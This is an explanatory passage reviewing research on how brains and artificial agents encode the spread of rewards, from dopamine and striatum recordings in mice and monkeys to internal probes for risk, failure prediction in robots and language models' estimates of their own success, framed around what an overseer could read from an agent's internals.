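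A second experiment used odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a fixed reward. If all dopamine neurons shared a single prediction, each neuron's response to the 50% odour would fall at the same relative position between its responses to the other two. In 10 of 31 dopamine neurons, the response was significantly more optimistic than average, meaning closer to the response to the 90% odour, and in 9 it was significantly more pessimistic. By chance, about 3 would have differed in either direction. Nearby neurons that probably supply the predictions to the dopamine neurons showed the same mixture. In one mouse, 12 of 36 were optimistic and 11 pessimistic.

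The theory also predicts that neurons that respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones should be optimistic, meaning that their reward predictions are high. The researchers fitted separate straight lines to each neuron's responses above and below its reversal point, and used the two slopes as α⁺ and α⁻. The resulting τ averaged 0.48, but many neurons were reliably above or below that. Neurons with a higher τ had higher reversal points, as predicted. The researchers measured τ and the reversal points on separate halves of the trials, so a shared measurement error could not have produced the correlation.

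### Decoding the distribution

Each neuron now has a reversal point V and an asymmetry τ. Dabney and colleagues treated V as the τ-expectile of an unknown distribution. They then used essentially the same imputation step that expectile agents need to recover a set of sample rewards, and smoothed the samples into a curve.

The decoding results are good for a sample of a few dozen cells. The decoded curve reproduced several peaks of the true reward distribution. The same procedure failed on simulated neurons that all learned the mean. In the odour experiment, the reward probabilities that best fitted the neurons were close to the true 10%, 50% and 90%.

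However, a few expectiles do not uniquely determine a distribution. The predictions 2.4, 4 and 5.6 in the table are consistent with an even chance of 2 or 6 µl. They are equally consistent with an 80% chance of 4 µl, a 10% chance of 0.4 µl and a 10% chance of 7.6 µl. If the decoder can only use rewards between 2 and 6 µl, only the first distribution fits. The main decoding in the mouse study also restricted the decoded distribution to the range of rewards that the mice had received. Without that restriction, the results were similar but more variable.

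The neurons contained information about the shape of the distribution, and the experimenters' knowledge of the task helped them decode that shape more clearly. An overseer decoding an agent's estimate for an unfamiliar action may not know the range of outcomes. This makes judging risk seriously difficult, because the worst outcome is 2 µl in one of these decoded distributions and 0.4 µl in the other.

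### The same mean with a different spread

In the seven-size experiment, the mice learned only one distribution, and in the odour experiment, the three odours differed in mean reward. Neither experiment shows whether the brain distinguishes two options that differ only in spread, as actions A and B do. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to test this in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*.

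The experiments used the three distributions in the table: no water, a fixed 4 µl, and an even chance of 2 or 6 µl. Two odours signalled each distribution, for six in all. In their 2024 preprint, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues report recordings from 13,997 neurons in 12 mice over 71 sessions. The neurons were in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives most of its dopamine from the midbrain. The main analysis used the last second before the water arrived, which began one second after the odour ended.

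Mice lick in anticipation of water. These mice licked more after the Fixed and Variable odours than after the Nothing odours, but equally after Fixed and Variable. Their facial movements, whisking, pupil size and running did not reliably differ between the two either. Their behaviour alone therefore gave no evidence that they had learned any difference between the Fixed and Variable odours.

The neurons distinguished Fixed odours from Variable ones. The researchers looked for the directions along which the whole population's activity varied most across odours. The first direction accounted for about 73% of the variation and separated rewarded odours from unrewarded ones. The second accounted for 10% and separated Fixed from Variable. Along this second direction, a Fixed odour and a Variable odour were further apart than two odours with the same distribution. The two directions are at right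 angles because the method always makes them so, but separate tests with classifiers also found that the information about spread was at right angles to the information about the mean.

A classifier trained to distinguish one Fixed odour from one Variable odour might learn only to tell the smells apart. Each distribution had two odours, so the researchers trained the classifier on one pair and tested it on the other, and it still performed better than chance. Activity also changed in a similar direction from Variable to Fixed for both pairs. A more flexible decoder, a small neural network, predicted whole reward distributions and generalised to odours that were not in its training data.

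Some neurons consistently preferred Variable odours and others preferred Fixed ones. But after removing the effect of the mean, the researchers found fewer neurons whose firing tracked variance than ordinary preferences for particular odours would produce. The evidence that neurons encode reward distributions came from the pattern across the population, so a search for individual "risk neurons" would probably have missed it.

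It is less certain that the second direction represents variance in particular. Compared with Fixed, Variable has higher variance, a better best outcome, a worse worst outcome and an uncertain result, and any of these could cause the difference. An overseer would want to know which, because a direction that represents an unusually good best outcome would be a poor warning of danger.

### Dopamine and the two tails

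If the striatum learns a distribution from dopamine errors, removing dopamine before training should impair that learning. Lowet and colleagues tested this by injecting a toxin into one side of the brain in mice that had not yet learned the task. The toxin killed many of the dopamine neurons that project to the injected area. In five mice, they later compared 2,596 neurons on the injected side with 2,283 on the other side.

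Both sides separated rewarded odours from unrewarded ones equally well. The injected side separated Fixed from Variable less well, and the direction of the difference was less consistent between odour pairs. This suggests that the brain can learn averages and spreads in partly different ways. But some dopamine neurons on the injected side probably survived, and information about averages could have reached that side from the rest of the brain. The Harvard MCB article *How Brains (and AI) Use Variability in Rewards to Bolster Learning*, which Lowet and senior researcher Naoshige Uchida wrote about the published study, reasonably describes the signs of distributional learning as reduced.

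The striatum has two main types of output neuron, D1 and D2, named after their dopamine receptors. D1 neurons strengthen their connections mostly after good surprises, and D2 neurons mostly after bad ones. One hypothesis is that this difference leads D1 neurons to learn optimistic predictions, which cover the upper tail of the reward distribution, and D2 neurons to learn pessimistic ones, which cover the lower tail. Unlike D1 neurons, D2 neurons fire less as the predicted reward rises.

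The table gives two predictions to test. For the optimistic neuron, the Variable odour (5.6) should be further from Nothing (0) than the Fixed odour (4) is. For the pessimistic neuron, Variable (2.4) should be closer to Nothing than Fixed is. Microscope imaging of 945 D1 neurons in four mice and 1,106 D2 neurons in four others showed this pattern. This is fairly strong evidence, because if both types learned only the mean, Fixed and Variable would be the same distance from Nothing.

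They also used light to switch D1 or D2 neurons on or off in other mice while measuring anticipatory licking. In their model, the amount of licking depends on the average of all the predictions. If τ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the experimenter pushes every optimistic prediction up to 8 µl, the largest reward in these sessions, the average rises by 4 µl for Nothing, 2 µl for Fixed and 1.5 µl for Variable. Across the manipulations, the full model fitted the changes in licking better than most alternatives, although a version with quantiles instead of expectiles did about as well. The published study measured licking over the last half-second before the reward, while the preprint used the last second. According to the notes in *Data from: An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2024), the two windows give qualitatively identical results.

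These manipulations show that the neurons influence behaviour, but not that the mice use the spread of the reward distribution, because the model reduces the whole population to an average before predicting licks. The mice may have had information about risk that did not affect their behaviour in this task.

### Other regions and other formats

Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, looked for the same signs in two macaques that chose between pictures signalling different probabilities of a fixed reward. The researchers analysed neurons whose activity behaved like a prediction error. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region involved in learning and decisions, 41 of 213 neurons met this criterion.

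Reversal points varied across these neurons. Estimates of these points from separate halves of the trials correlated at 0.44, and estimates from two different sets of pictures correlated at 0.41. As in the mouse dopamine neurons, those with a steeper response to good surprises had more optimistic reversal points. Neurons towards the front of the region were also more optimistic.

In this experiment, though, differences in reversal points are weaker evidence that neurons learn different parts of a distribution. The researchers defined the reversal point as the reward probability at which a neuron's firing crossed its own average, so it measures how curved the neuron's response is, and neurons could differ in curvature for other reasons.

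A second experiment provides better evidence because the monkeys had to keep learning. The value of each of four cues changed every five to nine trials. An optimistic neuron should raise its prediction quickly after a good surprise and lower it slowly after a bad one, and a pessimistic neuron should do the opposite. Among 94 anterior cingulate neurons, the model that best predicted held-out firing gave each neuron separate learning rates and response slopes for good and bad surprises. The balance between the learning rates was stable across halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.62.

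Muller and colleagues found no consistent diversity of this kind in two other prefrontal regions. However, only 7 neurons in one region and 26 in the other met the criterion in the first experiment, so a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Rewards also differ in when they arrive, and a distribution of discounted returns obscures this timing. According to Neuroscience News, Sousa and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine neurons as a population encode a map of possible outcomes across time and magnitude. Someone reading such a map could distinguish a small imminent loss from a large distant one.

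Reward coding in the amygdala, a region best known for its role in emotion, takes a different format. In *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes*, Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza (2025) showed two monkeys one cue for the probability of a reward, then another for its size. They defined risk as the reward's variance, m²p(1 − p) for size m and probability p, so the monkeys' brains had to combine the two cues to represent it.

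Of the 483 recorded neurons, which were chosen mainly because they seemed to respond to the task, 99 carried a signal for variance that reward probability, reward size and expected value did not explain. The clearest cases were 33 neurons that responded to the risk implied by the probability cue alone and then to the combined risk after the second cue. Decoders that used the whole population distinguished high from low probability after the first cue, and high from low risk after the second, with good accuracy. Expected value was harder to decode, and no more individual neurons coded it than would be expected by chance.

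Variance and reward size were correlated in this experiment, so some of the 99 neurons may have responded to size rather than variance. In a resampling test, 38 of them showed a reliable risk signal without a reliable size signal, which still supports the main finding.

Variance is an imperfect measure of danger because rewards with probabilities of 25% and 75% have the same variance, 0.1875m², even though the monkey gets nothing three times as often at 25%. An expectile code could distinguish the two, but a variance code has the advantage that a simple probe could find it without first reconstructing the distribution.

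No single risk attitude explains the monkeys' behaviour. When they chose between options, both were somewhat risk-seeking, one of them only when the probability of reward was low. In the recording task, where they had no choice, both were more likely to abandon high-risk trials. The same variance signal might therefore accompany opposite responses in different situations, so an overseer who could read it would still need to learn how the animal uses it.

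### The dispute over what the neurons encode

Dopamine neurons could look optimistic or pessimistic without learning a distribution. Dabney and colleagues simulated several ways in which this could happen:

- Random noise around one shared prediction gives neurons different reversal points, but these do not agree between halves of the data.
- A constant bias in each neuron makes the reversal points stable, but then neurons with steeper responses to good surprises have lower reversal points, the opposite of what the recordings show.
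- If neurons share a prediction and differ only in their slopes, the analysis can wrongly find different reversal points, but it does not find the positive correlation between slope and reversal point.

They also found that their method could have created this correlation between slopes and reversal points. Dopamine responses level off for large rewards, and fitting straight lines to curved responses can produce a false correlation. The correlation remained when they fitted curves that level off, so the straight-line fits probably do not explain it.

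Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, shows that the curvature itself could be the source of the optimism. In this model, a neuron does not have separate learning rates. It converts each reward R into

U(R) = Rⁿ / (σⁿ + Rⁿ)

and learns the ordinary average of U. The constant σ sets the reward size at which the response reaches half its maximum, and n sets how sharply it rises. Neuroscientists call this kind of scaling *normalisation* and have found it in many parts of the brain.

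With n = 2 and the Variable odour, a neuron with σ = 2 µl converts the two rewards into 0.5 and 0.9 and learns their average, 0.7. A reward of about 3.1 µl would also convert to 0.7, so that is the neuron's reversal point, and it looks pessimistic. A neuron with σ = 20 µl has a reversal point of about 4.4 µl and looks optimistic. Both neurons learned in the same way and differ only in how they scale rewards. For the Fixed odour, both would have a reversal point of 4 µl.

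Louie presents this as a mechanism for distributional learning, although people sometimes treat it as a rival. The two neurons still differ on Variable and match on Fixed, so together they carry information about the spread. When Louie simulated 40 such neurons in four reward environments, the usual decoding procedure recovered the distributions. However, in this model a neuron's responses can be asymmetric without asymmetric learning, so the exact probabilities that a decoder calculates may depend on an incorrect assumption about how the neurons learned.

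Lowet and colleagues mention accounts that question whether the brain has a probabilistic code for value at all. The best reply is their own equal-means experiment, because it does not depend on reversal points or on any particular kind of code. If the striatum encoded only a mean and the odour's identity, we would not expect the difference between one Fixed and one Variable odour to generalise to another pair.

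The striatum could encode something about spread without encoding a full distribution. A single learned number for how surprising the outcome tends to be would also separate Fixed from Variable. The opposite patterns in D1 and D2 neurons are harder to explain that way, but they don't require every detail of the expectile model. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning* (Jaskir and Frank, 2023) proposes another role for the two pathways. In its model, one pathway emphasises the history of good outcomes for each action, the other emphasises the bad outcomes, and dopamine amplifies whichever pathway suits the environment.

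Differences between dopamine neurons may have other causes too. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* that separate groups of these neurons carry different amounts of information about rewards and about the animal's behaviour. "Distributional" in their title means that information is spread across groups of cells, not that the brain encodes a probability distribution.

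*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports new evidence that dopamine neurons signal the difference between expected and actual reward. This supports the standard prediction-error theory but does not decide between it and distributional learning, which also uses prediction errors. The two theories differ on whether all the neurons measure their errors against the same prediction.

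There is strong evidence that populations of neurons carry information about the spread of rewards. There is weaker evidence that they use expectiles specifically, because quantiles and normalised averages can explain many of the same recordings.

### Applying this to artificial networks

These experiments suggest that an artificial agent might encode its risk estimate in the spread of many internal predictions, some above the mean and some below, with no single unit that tracks risk. A researcher who averaged those predictions or tested units one at a time could miss the estimate. But a network may not use this format. The brain's version probably depends on neurons that respond differently to good and bad surprises, and an agent trained only to predict averages has no such built-in asymmetry.

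The equal-means design is easier to transfer than the format. A researcher could give an agent two unrelated labels for each of actions A and B, which both have a mean of 10, and let it learn the outcomes. A probe trained to separate one label for A from one label for B should also separate the other two. If it does, neither the mean nor the appearance of the labels can explain its success. The researcher should also check whether the agent behaves differently towards A and B, because if it does, the probe might be detecting a planned choice instead of an estimate of risk.

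The design can also match the variance. The data notes for the published mouse study list a task that compares uniform with bimodal rewards, which differ in shape. For an overseer, a more useful pair would have the same mean and variance but different worst outcomes, like B and its mirror image, which returns 9 nearly always and 109 one time in a hundred. A probe that detects only variance would fail to distinguish them.

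The animal experiments did not test rare, large losses. The bad outcome was typically less water or none, and the least likely outcomes occurred about once in ten trials. An agent that has learned to distinguish a 2 µl reward from a 6 µl one may have learned nothing about a 1% chance of losing 89.

An agent could encode a distribution for reasons that have little to do with caution. Learning about spread may help a network build a better description of its situation, even if it chooses actions by their average reward. Dabney and colleagues trained one ordinary and one distributional agent on the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, then froze both and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the screen from each agent's last internal layer. The reconstruction was substantially better for the distributional agent, which suggests that predicting a whole distribution made it keep more information about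 the game. In the mice, too, odours were harder to decode on the side of the brain that had lost dopamine.

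## Risk information in game-playing and robot agents trained without a distribution

Most artificial agents have neither an output layer for return distributions nor the brain's mix of optimistic and pessimistic neurons. Engineers train them to maximize reward on average or to copy human demonstrations. A literature search found no study that decodes the variance of returns, or a tail probability separately from the average, from such an agent's activations. Researchers have decoded average returns, plans, beliefs about hidden facts and signs of failure, some of which contain part of the information a risk estimate would need.

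### What an average-reward agent has reason to store

Many agents are trained with a *critic*, a network that predicts the return from a situation or action and outputs a single number, v. Training usually minimises the average of (v − G)², where G is the return that the agent goes on to collect. For action B, this average is

0.99(v − 11)² + 0.01(v + 89)² = (v − 10)² + 99

and for action A it is just (v − 10)². Both are smallest at v = 10. The extra 99 is B's variance, and since it does not depend on v, it gives training no reason to change the critic's output. A perfect critic therefore outputs 10 for both actions.

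The critic's hidden layers might hold more information about the gamble, depending on how the agent encounters it. If a written description gives the probability p of a loss, the gain g and the loss l, the network needs all three to calculate the mean, (1 − p)g − pl. A probe on an early layer could probably recover p, but this would show only that the network had encoded p from the description, not that it had assessed the risk. If the agent instead sees only a button labelled "B" and learns by pressing it, its input doesn't include the 1% chance of loss. Training only has to link the label to the number 10, so any trace of the spread would be a by-product.

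Sometimes, though, an agent has to keep track of uncertainty to earn the highest average reward. Suppose one slot machine in a hundred is faulty and loses 89 on every try, while the rest always pay 11. On the first try, an unknown machine has the same outcome distribution as B. After that, the agent should keep playing if it won and walk away if it lost, so it needs to remember the result and infer whether the machine is faulty. Researchers call a probability distribution over hidden facts like this a *belief*. Here, the probability the agent assigns to the machine being faulty is also its probability of a loss.

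### Value probes in Pong

If researchers cannot find an agent's estimate of its average return, they are unlikely to find an estimate of the spread of returns. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for the estimate of the average in agents trained to play Pong with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). This common method trains a critic, which estimates value, alongside a *policy network*, which picks the actions. The policy network has less need than the critic to represent value, because it can pick actions by ranking them without estimating how good each one is.

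The researchers trained supervised probes to match the critic's output. They also tried *contrast-consistent search*, which needs no labels. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth v to one player is worth −v to the other. The researchers ran the network on each moment of play from both players' perspectives and searched for a direction along which the two readouts sum to zero. A second term in the loss function ruled out the trivial answer of zero for every position.

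The unsupervised method found value in the late layers of the critic, but only the supervised probes found it in the policy network. In some layers, the unsupervised probe instead detected which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. These features also reverse when the players swap perspectives, so the method, which relies on that symmetry, cannot distinguish them from value.

This is weak evidence, and Dumas and colleagues present it as an initial exploration. They did not measure how closely the probes matched the real returns or the critic's estimates, and they did not thoroughly test a correction meant to remove the ball features. The critic was also poor, predicting mostly even values until the ball had passed the agent. A supervised probe could match such labels fairly well just by detecting that the ball had gone past.

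### Decoded plans in Sokoban

The evidence that an agent can hold information about its own future is much stronger. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. One careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agent is *model-free*, which means its designers did not give it an explicit model of the game to plan with.

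For each square of the grid, the researchers trained one linear probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". The labels came from the agent's later moves. The simplest probes used only one layer's 32 activations for that square, yet they did far better than probes trained on the board itself. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent were using the time to improve its plan.

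The researchers then altered the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path and normally took the short one. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short path, and the appropriate movement direction to those at the start of the long path. In the last of the network's three layers, this made the agent solve the level by the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random directions of similar size. In another 200 levels, the same technique made the agent push a box along a longer route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random directions. The box intervention worked less well in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random directions.

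An overseer who knew the rules of Sokoban could use a decoded plan to spot a disastrous push before the agent made it. But the game has no chance events, and the plan describes only one future. The probe assigns a probability to each direction, but this reflects how well the activations predict the agent's next move, not how likely that move is to go wrong. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports a similar result for model-free agents that forage for food. A linear decoder could predict an agent's position up to 50–100 steps ahead from its current memory, but it also gave only one path.

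### Memory that tracks a belief

A *recurrent network* has a memory, called its hidden state, which it updates after every observation. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* points out that beliefs can be updated in the same way, by calculating a new belief from the old one and the latest observation. A recurrent network that learns only to estimate average returns might therefore come to store something like a belief.

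Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied agents that could observe only part of their situation. They calculated or approximated the correct belief at each step, then estimated how much knowing the agent's hidden state reduced uncertainty about that belief, a quantity called *mutual information*. During training, the mutual information rose for facts relevant to choosing the best action and fell for irrelevant ones. Agents whose hidden states had more information about the belief earned higher returns.

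The fall suggests that training for average reward can remove information about uncertainty when that information does not help the agent earn more. B's spread is a plausible example, because an agent that presses the button once and stops gains nothing on average from knowing it. Mutual information counts every kind of dependence, however complicated, so a high value does not mean that a simple probe could read the belief.

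*Meta-learned* agents depend on such memories even more. Their designers train them on many randomly drawn tasks. The weights then stay fixed, and the agent adapts to each new task by updating its memory. For slot machines that either pay out or don't, with unknown odds, the best possible agent only has to store the number of wins and losses on each machine.

A researcher who could decode those counts could calculate both the risk and how uncertain the agent should be about it. Suppose an agent starts out treating every loss probability as equally likely. After s wins and f losses, it should put the chance of a loss on the next try at (f + 1)/(s + f + 2). This is 1/6 after four wins and no losses, and also after nine wins and one loss. But the standard deviation of its belief about the loss probability is 14 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second.

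In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared the memories of meta-learned agents with those of the best possible agents in ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks. They trained small networks to translate each kind of memory into the other. The translations were accurate in almost all cases, and the two kinds of agent behaved almost identically.

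However, the result is least convincing for agents trained only on reward. In the slot-machine tasks, the translation was often about as accurate for untrained networks as for trained ones. The researchers suspect that even a random recurrent network preserves enough of its recent history for the translation to work, in which case the translating network may be doing the counting. Training made a clearer difference in the prediction tasks, but those networks were trained with the log score to predict the whole distribution of the next observation, so they are not examples of agents trained on averages alone.

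Slot machines that pay 1 or nothing are also a poor test of whether an agent tracks risk separately from value. If the average payoff is m, the variance is m(1 − m), so anyone who can decode the average can calculate the variance.

### Making meta-learned agents cautious

Like any agent that maximises average reward, a meta-learned agent is normally indifferent between A and B. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, made such agents cautious by changing the world in which they train. During training, the environment uses the agent's own value estimates to make bad outcomes more common. If an outcome o has true probability T(o) and the agent values it at V(o), the outcome occurs with a probability proportional to

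T(o) × e^(βV(o))

The agent still learns an average, but it is now roughly the true mean plus β times the variance, so a negative β makes the agent cautious and a positive one risk-seeking.

With β = −0.01, the agent loses in 2.7% of its training tries of B instead of 1%, and its average payoff falls from 10 to 8.3, so it will prefer A. An overseer who decoded its estimate of the chance of a loss might find 2.7% and think it was a mistake, when the designer had intended it as caution. In agents trained this way, an overseer can no longer separate the risk estimate from the risk attitude by reading the estimate.

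In the experiments, agents chose between an urn of ten white marbles, worth nothing, and an urn with a random mix of white, green (+1) and red (−1) marbles. With β = −1, they chose the white urn most of the time. They chose the mixed urn more often as β rose, especially when its payoffs were most variable. With β = 0, they were nearly risk-neutral.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained agents to respond to *ambiguity*, meaning payoffs or odds that the agent does not know. Twenty agents learned the value of urns with familiar colours. Another agent then learned to choose using the average and the spread of those twenty agents' value estimates. The twenty disagreed more as the researchers added more yellow marbles, a colour none of the agents had encountered. The final agent avoided yellow if an earlier unfamiliar colour, blue, had brought losses, and sought it out if blue had brought gains.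 These experiments tested behaviour and did not decode a risk estimate from inside any one network. Disagreement between networks is a useful sign of ignorance, and an overseer can calculate it without a probe, but only by training and running all twenty networks.

### Predicting what a robot's movement will do

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into a short sequence of movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate demonstrations. Many VLAs therefore never receive a reward, and their training does not require them to estimate the return.

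Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether a vision-language-action model's activations contain information about the effects of its movements. In their simulation, a robot had to put two mugs on two plates. From each of 404 moments, they ran 32 alternative movement sequences and recorded where the mugs ended up. A probe that used only the activations predicted the mugs' heights after the movement with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.64 for one mug and 0.62 for the other. When the probe also received a summary of the movement, these scores rose to 0.95 and 0.96.

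An overseer could use such a probe to predict the effects of movements the robot has not chosen, which is a large part of judging risk. But the probe gives only one position for each movement, with no estimate of how much that position could vary. If a mug usually stays upright but sometimes tips over, a single predicted height might not reflect the risk of tipping.

Jeong and colleagues could read a quantity from the model's activations without being able to control it reliably. Adding the probe's direction to the activations produced at most three quarters of the possible effect, and adding the direction for an object's current position often moved things the wrong way. They got reliable control, at 138 of 140 tested moments, only after accounting for how the model turns activations into movements.

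### Detecting failure from a robot's activations

Failure detectors come closest to reading a tail probability. If a robot gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, the probability of failure is the probability of a return below 1. But it is also 1 minus the average return, so a perfect failure detector gives the same information as a perfect critic and cannot show whether the robot estimates risk separately from average return.

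*SAFE* (2025) trained small networks to detect failure from the final-layer activations of several vision-language-action models, using attempts labelled as successes or failures. The best average AUROC was 0.82 on tasks included in the training data and 0.78 on new tasks. Output-token probabilities and entropies were much worse at detecting failure, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.56 on the training tasks, which is close to chance. On new tasks, the trained networks had only a modest advantage over a much simpler method that only measured distances between activations, which reached 0.74.

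A detector can have a high AUROC and still warn too late. In one attempt shown in *SAFE*, the activations moved into a region typical of failures when the robot dropped a pot, which is when the attempt started to go wrong. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) therefore located a *point of no return* in failed attempts by a simulated robot. They had the robot try again from saved moments in each attempt and found the point after which its estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10%.

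Over all moments, a probe on the robot's activations had an AUROC of 0.80. Before the point of no return, this fell to 0.65. Rogers and colleagues also used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features, here 64 out of 2,048. A probe on these features scored 0.81 overall and 0.71 before the point of no return. The test set had only 95 attempts, and the 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 0.62 to 0.79. The usefulness of the warnings depended heavily on the predicted failure probability at which the alarm went off:

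| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning time, if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

These warnings may reveal little about the robot's own assessment of its chances. The activations came from layer 0, at the start of the network, where they probably reflect the camera image more than any judgement about it. Success rates also ranged from 12% to 80% across tasks, so a probe could predict outcomes fairly well by recognising the task. Of the 30 attempts in which one sparse feature was most active, 29 failed, but the feature was active when the robot was nearly stationary beside an object, which someone watching the video could also have noticed.

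In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get earlier warnings by training a detector only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure. They measured the share of failures it flagged in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms at the start of each attempt would score 20%. On one simulated benchmark, the new detector scored 75% on familiar tasks and 48% on new ones, compared with 76% and 35% for a *SAFE*-type detector. On a real robot, it scored 48% on familiar tasks but only 26% on new ones, not much better than random.

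The researchers also set the alarm threshold so that, with 90% confidence, the detector would meet targets for both false alarms and timely warnings. If the data could not support the targets, the method gave no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs for most targets. In the remaining runs, the detector always met both targets on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40–86% of these runs, depending on the target. This is much better than the older calibration methods they tested, which reached at most 21%, but an overseer could not rely on it as a guarantee.

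The value of an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. Podolinsky and colleagues give a formula for this based on Bayes' rule. Suppose a detector flags half of all failures and 15% of successes. If half of all attempts fail, 77% of its alarms are correct, but if 1% fail, only about 3% of its alarms are correct.

Some detectors need no examples of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures how far a robot's final-layer activations are from those in its fine-tuning data, and checks whether its successive movement plans agree. The distance indicates how unfamiliar the situation is, so it is closer to a measure of epistemic uncertainty than to a probability of failure. A robot may still succeed at an unfamiliar task, and *SAFE* criticises detectors that treat everything new as a failure.

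Restarting a simulator from saved moments, as Rogers and colleagues did, would also let researchers apply the equal-means design of the mouse experiments to agents like these. They could run an agent many times from each moment, find moments with the same average return but different tails, and test whether a probe can tell them apart. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) used such reruns to test agents that do have distributional output layers. In three Atari games, the risk implied by the agents' outputs had almost no correlation with the measured risk, even when the agents had learned to choose actions by CVaR.

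## Language models' internal estimates of whether they will succeed

A language model's answer to a maths question is either right or wrong, so a single probability of success, p, describes the whole outcome distribution, as it does for the robots' attempts. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and p is 0.99, then the worst 5% of answers are the 1% that are wrong and another 4% that are right. Their average value, the CVaR at 5%, is 0.8. An internal estimate of p is therefore a simple risk estimate.

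A model's estimate of whether it will succeed doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. Suppose an agent gives its cleanup script a 99% chance of working. If the script fails, it might stop with an error message or delete someone's thesis, and the estimate is 99% either way. The estimate also depends on what the designer counts as success, just as a return distribution does.

### Predicting correctness before the answer

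Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic did the early work on this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. To do this, they added an extra output to the network, called a value head, and read it at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

The training labels for P(IK), the probability the model assigns to "I know", came from 30 sampled answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Minimising the log score on these copies pushes the output towards 20/30. P(IK) therefore forecasts how often the model will succeed, which isn't quite the same as whether it knows the answer. For example, if someone asks for a composite number between 1 and 100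 and the model picks a number at random, it will be right about 75% of the time, and 75% is the correct figure for a risk estimate.

The largest model had 52 billion parameters. This is how well its P(IK) predicted success after training on trivia alone, and after training on the first four tasks in the table:

| Test task | Trivia training: AUROC | Trivia training: Brier | Four-task training: AUROC | Four-task training: Brier |
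|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows that ranking can transfer without calibration. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training that included arithmetic. On story completion, it gave low values to nearly every item, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always answering 50%.

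P(IK) did change sensibly with new information. For an obscure question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it was 18%. When the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question, it rose to 78%, although training had never included such articles.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tests whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question, reflects that model's abilities or only how hard the question is in general. It compares two models of the same size with different training data, A and B, on the questions that only one of them got right. Where only A was right, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. Where only B was right, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. So a fairly small part of the estimate is specific to the model.

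Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the whole network while training the value head for P(IK), so they showed that a model can learn to forecast its own success, but not that the forecast was present before training. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the question, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other kinds of factual question, and they did better than the models' stated confidence. They did less well on questions that needed mathematical reasoning.

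I would expect reasoning to be harder to forecast at that point, since success depends on steps the model hasn't taken yet.

 

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, after only a few tokens of a model's reasoning, a linear probe can predict whether the model will reach the right answer. After eight tokens, the probe's AUROC was more than 0.21 higher than that of the best baseline, which used output entropy and length and reached 0.59. According to the paper, the probe may still have picked up subtle cues, such as parts of numbers.

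### Harder and unfamiliar questions

An overseer will usually have to train a probe on tasks the model mostly gets right, then rely on it for tasks the model might get wrong. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) simulated this in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*. They trained probes on science and common-sense questions that three models answered with over 90% accuracy, then tested the probes on two much harder question sets, GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

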